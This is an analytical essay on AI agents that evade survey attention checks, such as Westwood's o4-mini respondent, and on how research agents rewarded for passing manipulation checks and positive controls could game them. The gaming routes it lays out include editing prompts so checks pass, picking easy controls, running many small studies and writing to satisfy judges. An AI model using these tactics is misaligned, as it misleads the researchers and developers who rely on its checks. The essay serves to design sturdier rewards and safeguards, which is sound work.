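Researchers who pay people to answer online surveys use attention checks, their version of the gold question, to catch participants who click through without reading. One kind seems to ask which sports a person plays, but a long paragraph above the options contains an instruction to ignore them and click on something else. Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez (2018), in *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?*, describe an early trial in which over 30 per cent of participants failed this check. The experiment's treatment affected only those who passed, so in that sample the check identified the people who were reading.

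Researchers infer from a correct answer that a person read the paragraph. The inference works because people who skip the paragraph nearly always tick a sport. It fails for a language model, which processes every word whether or not a person is present. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* (2026) points out that researchers designed the existing safeguards for inattention and misunderstanding, not for respondents that adapt to them.

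In these surveys, the respondent, or whoever runs it, games the check and misleads the researcher. A research agent that games its own controls would be in the researcher's position. The survey evidence is still relevant to such an agent because it shows how a check performs when a new kind of respondent takes it.

### An AI respondent

The political scientist Sean Westwood built a program that completes online surveys on its own, described in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025). One part reads the questions from the web page and enters the answers, with human-like pauses, mouse movements and typing errors. The other part, OpenAI's language model o4-mini, chooses the answers. For each survey it receives details of an invented person, such as age, education, income and party, and it keeps a record of its earlier answers so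 that later ones are consistent with them. A prompt of about 500 words tells it to answer as that person would, but gives no guidance on particular questions.

Westwood had an agent answer 20 attention checks from the research literature, each as 300 invented people. It made 10 errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8 per cent, and made no errors on 18 of the 20 checks.

Other checks also rarely detected the agent. One question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, and the agent always typed 17. Westwood also set tasks that are easy for a language model but hard for most people, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly. The agent declined 97.7 per cent of them. Westwood had refined the prompt on these tasks, so that figure may overstate how well the agent avoids detection. The attention checks are a fairer test because Westwood had not refined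 the prompt on them.

General knowledge questions came closest to exposing the agent. It named 74.8 per cent of US state capitals, which Westwood considers unrealistically high for a typical person.

To save time, Westwood took most of the answers straight from the language model, without using the part of the agent that types and moves the mouse. The 99.8 per cent pass rate therefore applies only to the content of the answers, and a survey company monitoring the keyboard might still detect the agent.

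A respondent may pass a check without having the ability it is meant to test. In *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026) gave three small language models a survey that included questions about pictures. The models could not see the pictures, but they passed the image attention check in every run they completed by reading the descriptions and file names attached to the pictures on the web page. When the researchers replaced the descriptions with meaningless labels, the models' performance on the check fell towards chance, while a model that could see the pictures still did well.

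### What screening does to the sample

Researchers usually discard participants who fail an attention check, which raises the agents' share of the sample if agents pass more reliably than people. Suppose 1,000 respondents include 600 attentive people, who pass each check 95 per cent of the time, 300 inattentive people, who pass 10 per cent of the time, and 100 agents, which pass 99.8 per cent of the time. The table assumes that passing one check doesn't affect the chance of passing the next.

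| Checks a respondent must pass | Attentive people left | Inattentive people left | Agents left | Agents' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 300 | 100 | 10% |
| 1 | 570 | 30 | 100 | 14% |
| 5 | 464 | 0 | 99 | 18% |

Going from one check to five removes the last inattentive people, but it also discards over a hundred attentive ones and only one agent.

The remaining agents can do more damage than the people they replace. Inattentive people mostly add noise, which tends to hide an effect. Westwood had the agent take part in an experiment on whether Americans are more willing to support a military strike on a non-democracy than on a democracy. The agent guessed the hypothesis in over 84 per cent of trials, and its answers showed a gap in support of about 34 percentage points, compared with about 9 in an earlier study of people. In a second experiment, on welfare, the agent inflated the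 effect by only 3 points.

### How many respondents are agents

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object in *Reply to Westwood* that showing an agent can pass these checks does not show that many agents are taking surveys. They argue that an agent would also have to build a credible account on a survey platform and avoid detection across many surveys, which Westwood did not test. One co-author works for Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants, and another used to advise it.

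Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, looked for AI agents on seven platforms. They first tried 12 detection tests on 211 people who took the survey in person, as a negative control, and on AI agents, as a positive control. Only five tests separated the two groups well, and the attention check was not one of them. The best test checked for unnatural typing and pasting. The other four were a multi-part task that people find hard, two instructions in transparent text that only a machine would read, and Google's reCAPTCHA, which checks for automated behaviour.

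Of the people tested in person, 2.4 per cent failed at least one of the five checks. On the platforms, the rate ranged from 6 per cent on Prolific to 41 per cent on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk). The Prolific rate is not clearly different from the in-person rate. Some of the failures on the platforms may come from people who looked up answers or pasted text.

The typing test alone caught every commercial agent that ran on an improved version of Westwood's prompt without human help. Westwood has withheld the code that enters his agent's answers, so his full system might be better at evading the test. Text alone is weaker evidence that a respondent is an agent. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) found that when agents imitated a whole respondent, the performance of text detectors fell towards chance, but the agents still left traces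 in their behaviour.

*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a study led by a Prolific researcher, found fewer agents. Of its 5,200 respondents, it flagged 11 to 16 per cent of those on MTurk and at most 1 per cent of those on every other platform. The flagged answers looked more like those of scripted bots than of language models. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific's detector had correctly classified 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people. Westwood objected that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and has not let outsiders examine the detector. Zhang and colleagues, whose tests are public, also found the lowest rate on Prolific and the highest on MTurk.

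People who paste in a chatbot's answers are a separate problem, and probably a more common one. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people in the summer of 2025 and used signs such as copying and pasting to estimate how many had help from a language model. The estimates ranged from under 10 per cent on Prolific to over 80 per cent on MTurk. They found no agents operating the browser, and they could not confirm which answers a model had written.

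Surveys that anyone can join through a link may be more exposed. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* (2026) describes one that collected 32 responses in three weeks and then jumped to 2,334 in the fourth. The researchers suspected that AI had generated most of them but had no proof.

Suspicions of bots can also be mistaken. Van der Stigchel and colleagues thought that odd response times in one of their datasets pointed to bots. In a reply, *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* (2026), Chetverikov compared the data with results from a similar offline task and concluded that the concerns were unfounded. Van der Stigchel's group accepted in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* that its markers could not establish that bots were present, but maintained that online studies are at risk.

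In a contest described by Zhang and colleagues, independent experts built six agents without seeing the survey, and the tests caught all six. Another expert, who knew every test and could practise on the survey, built an agent that got past all four tests it tried to evade (the expert left reCAPTCHA alone because of browsers' terms of use). This agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 for every $1 it earned, so Zhang and colleagues do not expect fraudsters to use it. Cost would be a weaker barrier for a research agent, which could practise during training at the developer's expense.

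### What a passed manipulation check establishes

An attention check tests whether a participant took in the treatment, and a manipulation check tests whether the treatment had its intended effect. In practice, researchers call both "manipulation checks". Westwood's agent passed a "manipulation check" about two programmes for fighting a disease that threatens 600 people. Under Program A, exactly 400 will die. Under Program B, there is a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that everyone will. When asked which programme's effect is more certain, the agent chose A. Researchers usually use this scenario to study whether wording changes attitudes to risk, but the answer shows only that the agent understood the text.

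When the treatment is meant to change a feeling, the manipulation check is usually a question such as "How anxious are you?" Hauser and colleagues examined 614 articles in five psychology journals and found manipulation checks in 204 of them. In 180 of those, the check was a verbal question that always came at the same point in the experiment.

Hauser and colleagues warn that a manipulation check can change what it measures. In one experiment they cite, making people sad lowered their satisfaction with life, but the effect disappeared if the researchers first asked them how they felt. A difference in ratings on the check therefore shows only what participants reported at that moment. Their feelings may change before the main measure, and something else the treatment changed may have caused the result.

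Researchers seldom validate their manipulation checks. Chester and Lasko (2020), in *Construct Validation of Experimental Manipulations in Social Psychology*, coded 348 manipulations published in a leading journal in 2017. Most of the manipulation checks were single questions that only looked suitable, and few met the criteria for real validation. About two-fifths of the manipulations had no support beyond seeming plausible. *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?* adds that only a third of the 348 manipulations had a check. It also cites Fiedler and colleagues' more hopeful view that proper manipulation checks could do much to improve psychological research.

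Published manipulation checks rarely fail. *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, a meta-analysis of experiments on moral judgement, includes 58 effect sizes from studies with a manipulation check, and the check was reported as successful for 56 of them. The treatments may have worked, or researchers may have left failed studies unpublished. Some checks were probably also easy to pass. The most common one compared response times, and a time limit will nearly always make people respond faster, whether or not it changes how they think.

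### Simulated participants

Some researchers now use language models in place of human participants. *How Well Do Simulated Population Samples with GPT-4 Align with Real Ones?* describes the results so far as mixed. Manipulation checks are very easy for a simulated participant to pass. Suppose a prompt says "You have just watched a terrifying film" and asks for an anxiety rating from 1 to 7. A person who watched the film might have found it silly. The model has only the description, and the word "terrifying" implies a high rating, so it can answer "6" even if nothing corresponding to anxiety affects its later answers.

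This is an argument, not an experimental finding, but related evidence makes it plausible. Westwood's agent guessed what researchers were looking for and shifted its answers to match. *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* (2026) cites work in which models gave more socially desirable answers when they inferred that someone was evaluating them. A model that has guessed the hypothesis could both pass the manipulation check and produce the predicted result. The two would then look like independent evidence, even though both came from the same guess.

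Hauser and colleagues recommend behavioural and non-verbal measures for people, but a simulated participant can only describe a racing heart. They also worry that the check will disturb the experiment. With a language model, a researcher can avoid this by putting the anxiety question to one copy and the main question to another, though this doesn't make the check any harder to pass.

A researcher could test the argument with a negative control for the manipulation check, meaning a treatment that sounds effective but doesn't work on people. Hauser and colleagues describe a candidate from the psychologist Stanley Schachter, who tried to make participants anxious by telling them that they were about to receive electric shocks. This worked in his first experiment, but in the follow-ups it did not significantly raise anxiety overall. If simulated participants reported strong anxiety in response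 to such a treatment, they would probably be answering from the description. The best choice would be a treatment tested on enough people to rule out a meaningful effect. It would also be unpublished, because a model's training data may include accounts of a famous one.

When a research agent runs a study on simulated participants, it controls both the experiment and the respondents. An agent rewarded for passing the manipulation check could add "You feel very anxious" to the treatment prompt. A trusted harness would run that prompt as written and record a pass.

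The invented probe study has a similar weak point. Its manipulation check asks human raters whether the rewritten texts sound sarcastic, and an agent might replace the raters with a language model to save money. If the model sees the instruction to make each text sarcastic, it may label the text sarcastic because of the instruction. The harness should therefore show it only the texts, shuffled together with sincere ones. Even then, a model that rates its own rewriting may give high ratings to its own clichés, such as starting every sarcastic text with "Oh, great", so the developer should still pay people to rate a sample.

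## Rewarding an agent for outcome-neutral criteria

One proposal, based on criteria 1E and 2A for Registered Reports, is to reward a research agent whenever its study passes its pre-specified checks, whatever the main result. Under this proposal, an agent that adds "You feel very anxious" to a prompt would receive the full reward.

Journals have offered Registered Reports since 2013, so there is some evidence about what happens when human researchers no longer need a positive result.

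### What changed for human researchers

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared the 71 Registered Reports that psychologists had published by November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96 per cent of the ordinary papers but only 44 per cent of the Registered Reports.

Replications often fail and were more common among the Registered Reports, but this explains only a little of the gap. O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, notes that 58 per cent of these Registered Reports were replications, compared with 3 per cent of the ordinary papers. According to the preprint of *An excess of positive results*, leaving out direct replications raised the figure for Registered Reports only to 50 per cent.

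O'Mahony matched 170 Registered Reports with 340 ordinary papers and also found less support for hypotheses in the Registered Reports. Chambers and Tzavella cite an analysis of 296 hypotheses from Registered Reports in several fields, in which about 60 per cent of results were null, roughly five times the usual rate. *Comparing positive rates in traditional articles and registered reports* (Tsai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller gap in sport and exercise science, where results supported the first hypothesis in 70 per cent of Registered Reports and 86 per cent of ordinary papers. With only ten Registered Reports in the sample, chance could explain the difference. When the researchers counted every hypothesis, the rates were 54 and 79 per cent.

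More honest reporting is probably part of the explanation. Chambers and Tzavella also suggest that authors who are sure of publication may test riskier ideas, and that the format may attract researchers who were already careful. Careless experiments produce null results too, so a developer can't tell from these rates alone whether the research got better or worse.

Ratings suggest that research quality did not get worse under Registered Reports. The Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021) describes a study by Soderberg and colleagues in which 353 researchers rated 29 Registered Reports and 57 comparison papers. Half of the comparison papers had the same lead authors as the Registered Reports, and the others were on similar topics in the same journals. Each reviewer read one paper of each kind and rated the question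 and methods before seeing the results. The Registered Reports had higher average ratings on all 19 criteria, with substantially higher ratings for the rigour of the methods and analysis and only slightly higher ratings for novelty.

This was an observational study, so more careful researchers may have been more likely to choose the format. O'Mahony adds that just over half of the reviewers correctly identified which paper was the Registered Report, and that those who believed in the format saw slightly larger differences. Chambers and Tzavella report that the results held among sceptical or neutral reviewers. The Center for Open Science promotes Registered Reports, and its director of research was one of the study's lead authors. *Characterizing Research on the Uptake, Impacts, and Process of Registered Reports*, a review presented in June 2026, still describes the evidence in psychology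 as limited.

### What the authors are rewarded for

Neither study shows what would happen if passing controls were itself rewarded. Researchers earn publication of a Registered Report with a plan, which reviewers approve before anyone runs a control. A failed control can still lead to rejection in principle, but Chambers and Tzavella report that three journals where Chambers edits Registered Reports had rejected no finished studies. This doesn't show how many controls failed, because some authors may have withdrawn their papers and editors may have accepted others with a caveat. But it suggests that authors had little to gain by faking a pass.

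A developer could copy this leniency by giving a fraction *f* of the full reward, R, for an honest report of a failed control. The agent would then gain only (1 − *f*)R by faking a pass, but it could receive *f*R for a broken experiment. Journals can keep *f* close to 1 because reviewers have already examined the plan, and because most authors have a reputation to protect and want to know the answer. An agent in training has neither incentive to do the work well.

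Journals also accept criteria that are too vague for an automatic reward. O'Mahony's coders had difficulty deciding whether the manipulation checks had passed in 12 per cent of the Registered Reports they assessed for this, compared with 2 per cent of the ordinary papers. About a quarter of the 170 Registered Reports had no publicly available plan, so outsiders could not confirm which checks the authors had promised.

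Researchers depart from their plans even without a motive to cheat. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* discusses poor adherence to registered plans in EEG research, which records brain activity from the scalp. Clayson, who studied the problem, thinks researchers short of time give small deviations a low priority.

### Paying for one task out of two

*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) describes the general problem of an employer who wants a worker to do two tasks but can measure only one. For example, a school that pays teachers by test scores may get more drilling for the test and less teaching of creative thinking.

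In a simple version of the model, the worker puts effort t₁ into the measured task and t₂ into the other. The effort costs the worker C(t₁, t₂), and the employer pays α for each unit of t₁. The worker chooses both efforts to maximise αt₁ − C(t₁, t₂). If the best choice includes some of each task, a small increase in pay changes the unmeasured effort by

dt₂/dα = −C₁₂ / (C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂²)

The subscripts mark second derivatives. The denominator is positive whenever the worker has a single best choice. If work on one task makes extra work on the other harder, C₁₂ is positive and higher pay for the measured task reduces effort on the other. If work on one makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and higher pay increases effort on both.

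When an hour on one task is a perfect substitute for an hour on the other, any bonus for the measured task leads the worker to put all their effort into it. The employer may then do better with a flat wage, if the worker will do a reasonable amount without a bonus.

A limited budget affects a language model much as dislike of effort affects a worker, even though the model may not dislike effort itself. If an agent has 48 hours, each hour it spends tuning the control is an hour it can't spend on the main experiment. But if a trusted harness runs the same pipeline on the control and main datasets, fixing a bug for the control also fixes it for the main experiment. Rewarding the agent for passing the control then improves the main experiment too, though only until the control passes and only in the steps that the two share.

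Li and colleagues trained a language model to write sections of research papers and found that a quality they had not rewarded got worse. Another model graded each section against a rubric, or list of criteria, on a scale where human writing scores 10. Training on one rubric raised the model's score on it from 8.1 to 11.0, but its score on a second rubric, not yet part of the reward, fell from 10.4 to 7.0. Another round of training brought the second score back to 10.4, and the score on a third rubric, never used in training, rose from 8.4 to 9.6. In a small blind comparison, the researchers preferred the trained model's sections to the original model's by 16 to 2.

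When Li and colleagues trained the same model to continue stories, its rubric score rose from 2.8 to 8.2, but its average sentence grew from 13 words to 27, compared with 17 for human authors. Adding a reward for matching human style, which a program computed from features such as sentence length, brought the average down to 20 without lowering the rubric score. So a developer can recover a neglected quality by measuring and rewarding it, but has to notice the decline first. These results concern prose, and a decline in an experiment's sensitivity would be harder to notice than longer sentences.

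### Where the pressure goes

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which a measure can stop tracking what it stands for. All four could affect a positive control:

- **Regressional:** The measure contains noise, so choosing the highest scores also selects for luck. An agent that keeps the best of 20 control runs does this.
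- **Extremal:** The link between the measure and quality breaks down at extreme values. A pipeline that finds the nonsense word 90 per cent of the time is probably sounder than one that finds it 60 per cent of the time. Pushing the rate from 99 to 99.9 may only make the pipeline better at finding rare words.
- **Causal:** The measure and quality go together because something else produces both. Careful researchers tend to run controls that pass, but making a control pass doesn't make the research careful.
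- **Adversarial:** Someone with a different aim exploits the measure, as an agent does when it special-cases a control.

Even with a trusted harness, an agent can increase its reward without breaking a rule. The simplest way is to choose an easy control. Another is to choose questions whose controls are likely to pass. Suppose the agent in the invented probe study can choose to study either sarcasm or text length. A control for length might pass 99 per cent of the time, and a realistic control for sarcasm 70 per cent. The agent would get more reward on average by studying length, even if nobody needs to know the answer.

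PCI Registered Reports' criteria would not prevent this. Its reviewers assess whether a question is scientifically valid, but the platform explicitly excludes judgements of importance or novelty. Chambers and Tzavella note that *PLOS Biology* and *Nature Human Behaviour* do judge the question's importance before the results exist. A developer would have to judge importance at that stage too, or assign the questions.

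An agent may also put its effort into whatever the control tests and neglect the rest. The nonsense-word control doesn't depend on the sarcasm labels, so the agent could take those labels from the easiest source and still pass. Any wrong labels would make a null result more likely.

### Matching the control to the effect

Suppose an agent tests whether a new study technique improves scores on a memory test. It recruits three groups of 20 people. The first uses the new technique. The second is the positive control and gets extra practice, which is already known to help. The third gets neither.

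Extra practice raises scores by 2 standard deviations, a standard deviation being a measure of how much scores vary between people. The new technique, if it works, raises them by 0.3. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.842)² / d²

people. For *d* = 0.3, that is about 175. The table shows how often controls of different strengths would pass. The last column also gives the chance that the study detects the new technique, if it works.

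| People per group | Control of 2 SD | Control of 0.8 SD | Control of 0.3 SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 93% | 28% | 8% |
| 20 | over 99% | 69% | 15% |
| 50 | over 99% | 98% | 32% |
| 100 | over 99% | over 99% | 56% |
| 175 | over 99% | over 99% | 80% |

With 20 people per group, the strong control passes almost every time, but the study would miss a working technique about 85 per cent of the time. If the technique had a 50 per cent chance of working beforehand, a null result would lower that chance only to 47 per cent. With 175 people per group, a null result would lower it to 17 per cent.

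The strong control also gives the agent a reason to keep its studies small. One study with three groups of 175 uses 525 people and earns one reward. With the same 525 people, the agent could run eight studies with 20 per group and would almost certainly be rewarded for all eight.

As with the nonsense word, setting a minimum statistical power for the control would not help. Some journals require 90 per cent, but the strong control reaches 93 per cent with only seven people per group.

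The fix is to use a positive control whose effect is as small as the effect of interest. A control with an effect of 0.3 standard deviations passes about 15 per cent of the time with 20 people per group and 80 per cent of the time with 175. An agent that can run only one study therefore has a strong reason to use a large sample.

Matching is not enough if the agent can run as many studies as it likes. If it divided the 525 people into 25 studies with seven per group, about two of the matched controls would pass, whereas with one large study it would earn 0.8 of a reward on average. The developer therefore also has to fix the number of studies or set a minimum study size.

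In software, the harness can make the control a better test by running it many times. It could plant an effect of 0.3 standard deviations in 100 fresh datasets of the same size as the real one, and require the pipeline to detect it in at least 70. A pipeline with 80 per cent power would pass more than 99 per cent of the time, while one with 56 per cent power would pass less than 1 per cent of the time. The harness would also need datasets with no effect as negative controls.

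The harness could test the memory study similarly by adding points to the scores of randomly chosen people in the untreated group. This would show whether the sample and the analysis could detect a small effect, but not whether participants had used the technique, because the harness would add the points after that step.

The agent should not decide how strong the control has to be. If it could declare that only effects of 0.8 standard deviations or more matter, it would need only 26 people per group for 80 per cent power. PCI Registered Reports tells authors to plan for the lowest available or meaningful estimate of the effect, because publication bias inflates published estimates. The developer or an independent reviewer should choose the smallest effect worth detecting before the agent designs the study. This choice is hard to automate because it requires knowledge of the subject.

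A suitable weak control may not exist, because a positive control needs an effect that researchers are sure about, and small effects are the hardest to establish. In the memory study, the developer might use a smaller amount of extra practice, but someone would first have to measure its effect in a large study. A control can also match the size of the effect being studied but differ from it in kind. For example, a pipeline that counts words can easily detect a faint nonsense-word signal and still miss sarcasm.

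### An agent that must keep its tests valid

AutoBenchmark may be the closest working system to the proposal. Li and colleagues had an agent write tests for other research agents. They wanted the tests to be hard, so a version of a test did better when the agents that attempted it, called solvers, scored lower. The easiest way to get low scores would be to write impossible tasks.

Two kinds of check guarded against that. The agent's own reference solution had to score at least 0.9 when the harness ran it. Five language-model judges then reviewed whether each version measured the ability it was meant to measure, was correct, could be solved by a stronger agent, was useful, and was sound overall. The system ran for ten rounds, and each new version started from the hardest one so far that had passed all five reviews.

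The reviews changed what the system selected. In one run, the fifth version had the lowest solver score so far, at 47.4, but the judges ruled that even a stronger agent could not fairly be expected to solve it. The system went back to the third version, and the eighth reached 43.5 with all five approvals. In the run without human direction, the first three versions all had a solver score of 100, so only the reviews distinguished them. The first version failed all five reviews and the third failed two.

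Li and colleagues varied how much direction people gave. The table compares the run without direction with two runs on Rebuttal Bench, which tests whether an agent can tell if an author's reply resolves a reviewer's criticism. The numbers are solver scores out of 100 on the final selected version, so a lower score means a harder version.

| Human direction | Muse Spark 1.1 | Muse Glimmer | Nemotron | Claude Opus 5 |
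|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (agent chose the topic) | 90 | 84 | 80 | 98 |
| One sentence | 84.4 | 83.7 | 81 | 83.1 |
| Detailed instructions and sources | 43.5 | 51.2 | 39.1 | 65.9 |

Without direction, the agent produced tests that passed all five validity reviews but were so easy that they couldn't distinguish between strong models. The agent probably lacked the skill to make harder tests, since it was supposed to make them hard. But an agent rewarded only for passing the reviews could have stopped there.

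Help during the work also mattered. Another run, on finding bugs that quietly harm model training, had stalled after five rounds. The researchers continued the run in two copies and gave one of them three instructions, including one to use complete source files instead of excerpts. Muse Spark's score fell to 64.2 in the copy with instructions and to 88.1 in the other.

These comparisons are rough because each benchmark had only ten tasks, and the result without direction comes from a single run on a different topic. The detailed instructions also came with a set of sources, so their separate effects are unclear.

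The agent could see how Muse Spark and Muse Glimmer had done on its earlier versions, and might have written tasks that targeted their particular weaknesses. Li and colleagues therefore also tested Nemotron and Claude Opus 5, whose results the agent never saw. Both of these models also scored much lower on the version with detailed instructions, so the difficulty was not specific to Muse Spark and Muse Glimmer.

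Before the solvers ran, another judge checked whether an independent author who had not seen any solver's answers would still make each revision. Making a known mistake less likely did not count as a reason for a revision.

The validity reviews were less protected against gaming. Muse Spark wrote the tests, attempted them, marked the answers and acted as all five judges. The agent also received the exact wording of the five criteria. The outside solvers' results could show that a benchmark was hard only for certain models, but not that it had been written to satisfy the judges' criteria. If the agent were rewarded for approvals, the developer would need separate judges, preferably including people, whose verdicts the agent never saw.

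Li and colleagues did not train the agent that wrote the tests, and Chen and colleagues did not train theirs to pass the capability check. Both studies show what happens when a system searches for high scores under a fixed set of checks. Training could have a stronger effect, because the agent would carry successful tricks over to new tasks. Li and colleagues list training the test-writing agent as future work.

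### When a new target is still an improvement

A new target can be better than the old one even if people or agents also aim for it. Registered Reports moved the reward from positive results to good plans, and reviewers rated the resulting papers more highly. A new target could also be better for research agents, because even an agent that chooses the nonsense-word control has to deliver a pipeline that works on something.

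The best case for the proposal is that cheating may cost more than sound work. Suppose that passing a control honestly costs *s* per study, a known trick costs *g*, and discovering the trick costs F. Over N studies, cheating is cheaper if

N > F / (s − g)

Suppose honest work costs $100 per study, and a trick for passing the controls costs $4,500 to discover and $10 per study to use. Cheating is then cheaper after 50 studies, and an agent in training could easily run more than that. But if the controls vary so much that each trick works only once, cheating costs $4,510 per study and honest work is always cheaper.

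Training reinforces a trick only if the model happens to try it and receives a reward. What the model learns therefore depends mainly on whether it stumbles on a way to cheat more often than it passes honestly. Varying the controls makes a trick less likely to be rewarded twice. But if honest work can rarely pass the controls, nearly all the rewarded attempts will be cheats. Developers should therefore check before training that a sound pipeline reliably passes the controls.

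If the controls are varied, hidden and as faint as the effect of interest, the easiest way for the agent to pass them may be to build a sensitive pipeline. Pursuing the reward would then improve the part of the study that the controls test. The developer would still have to choose the question, check the sarcasm labels and judge whether the agent's conclusions follow from its results.
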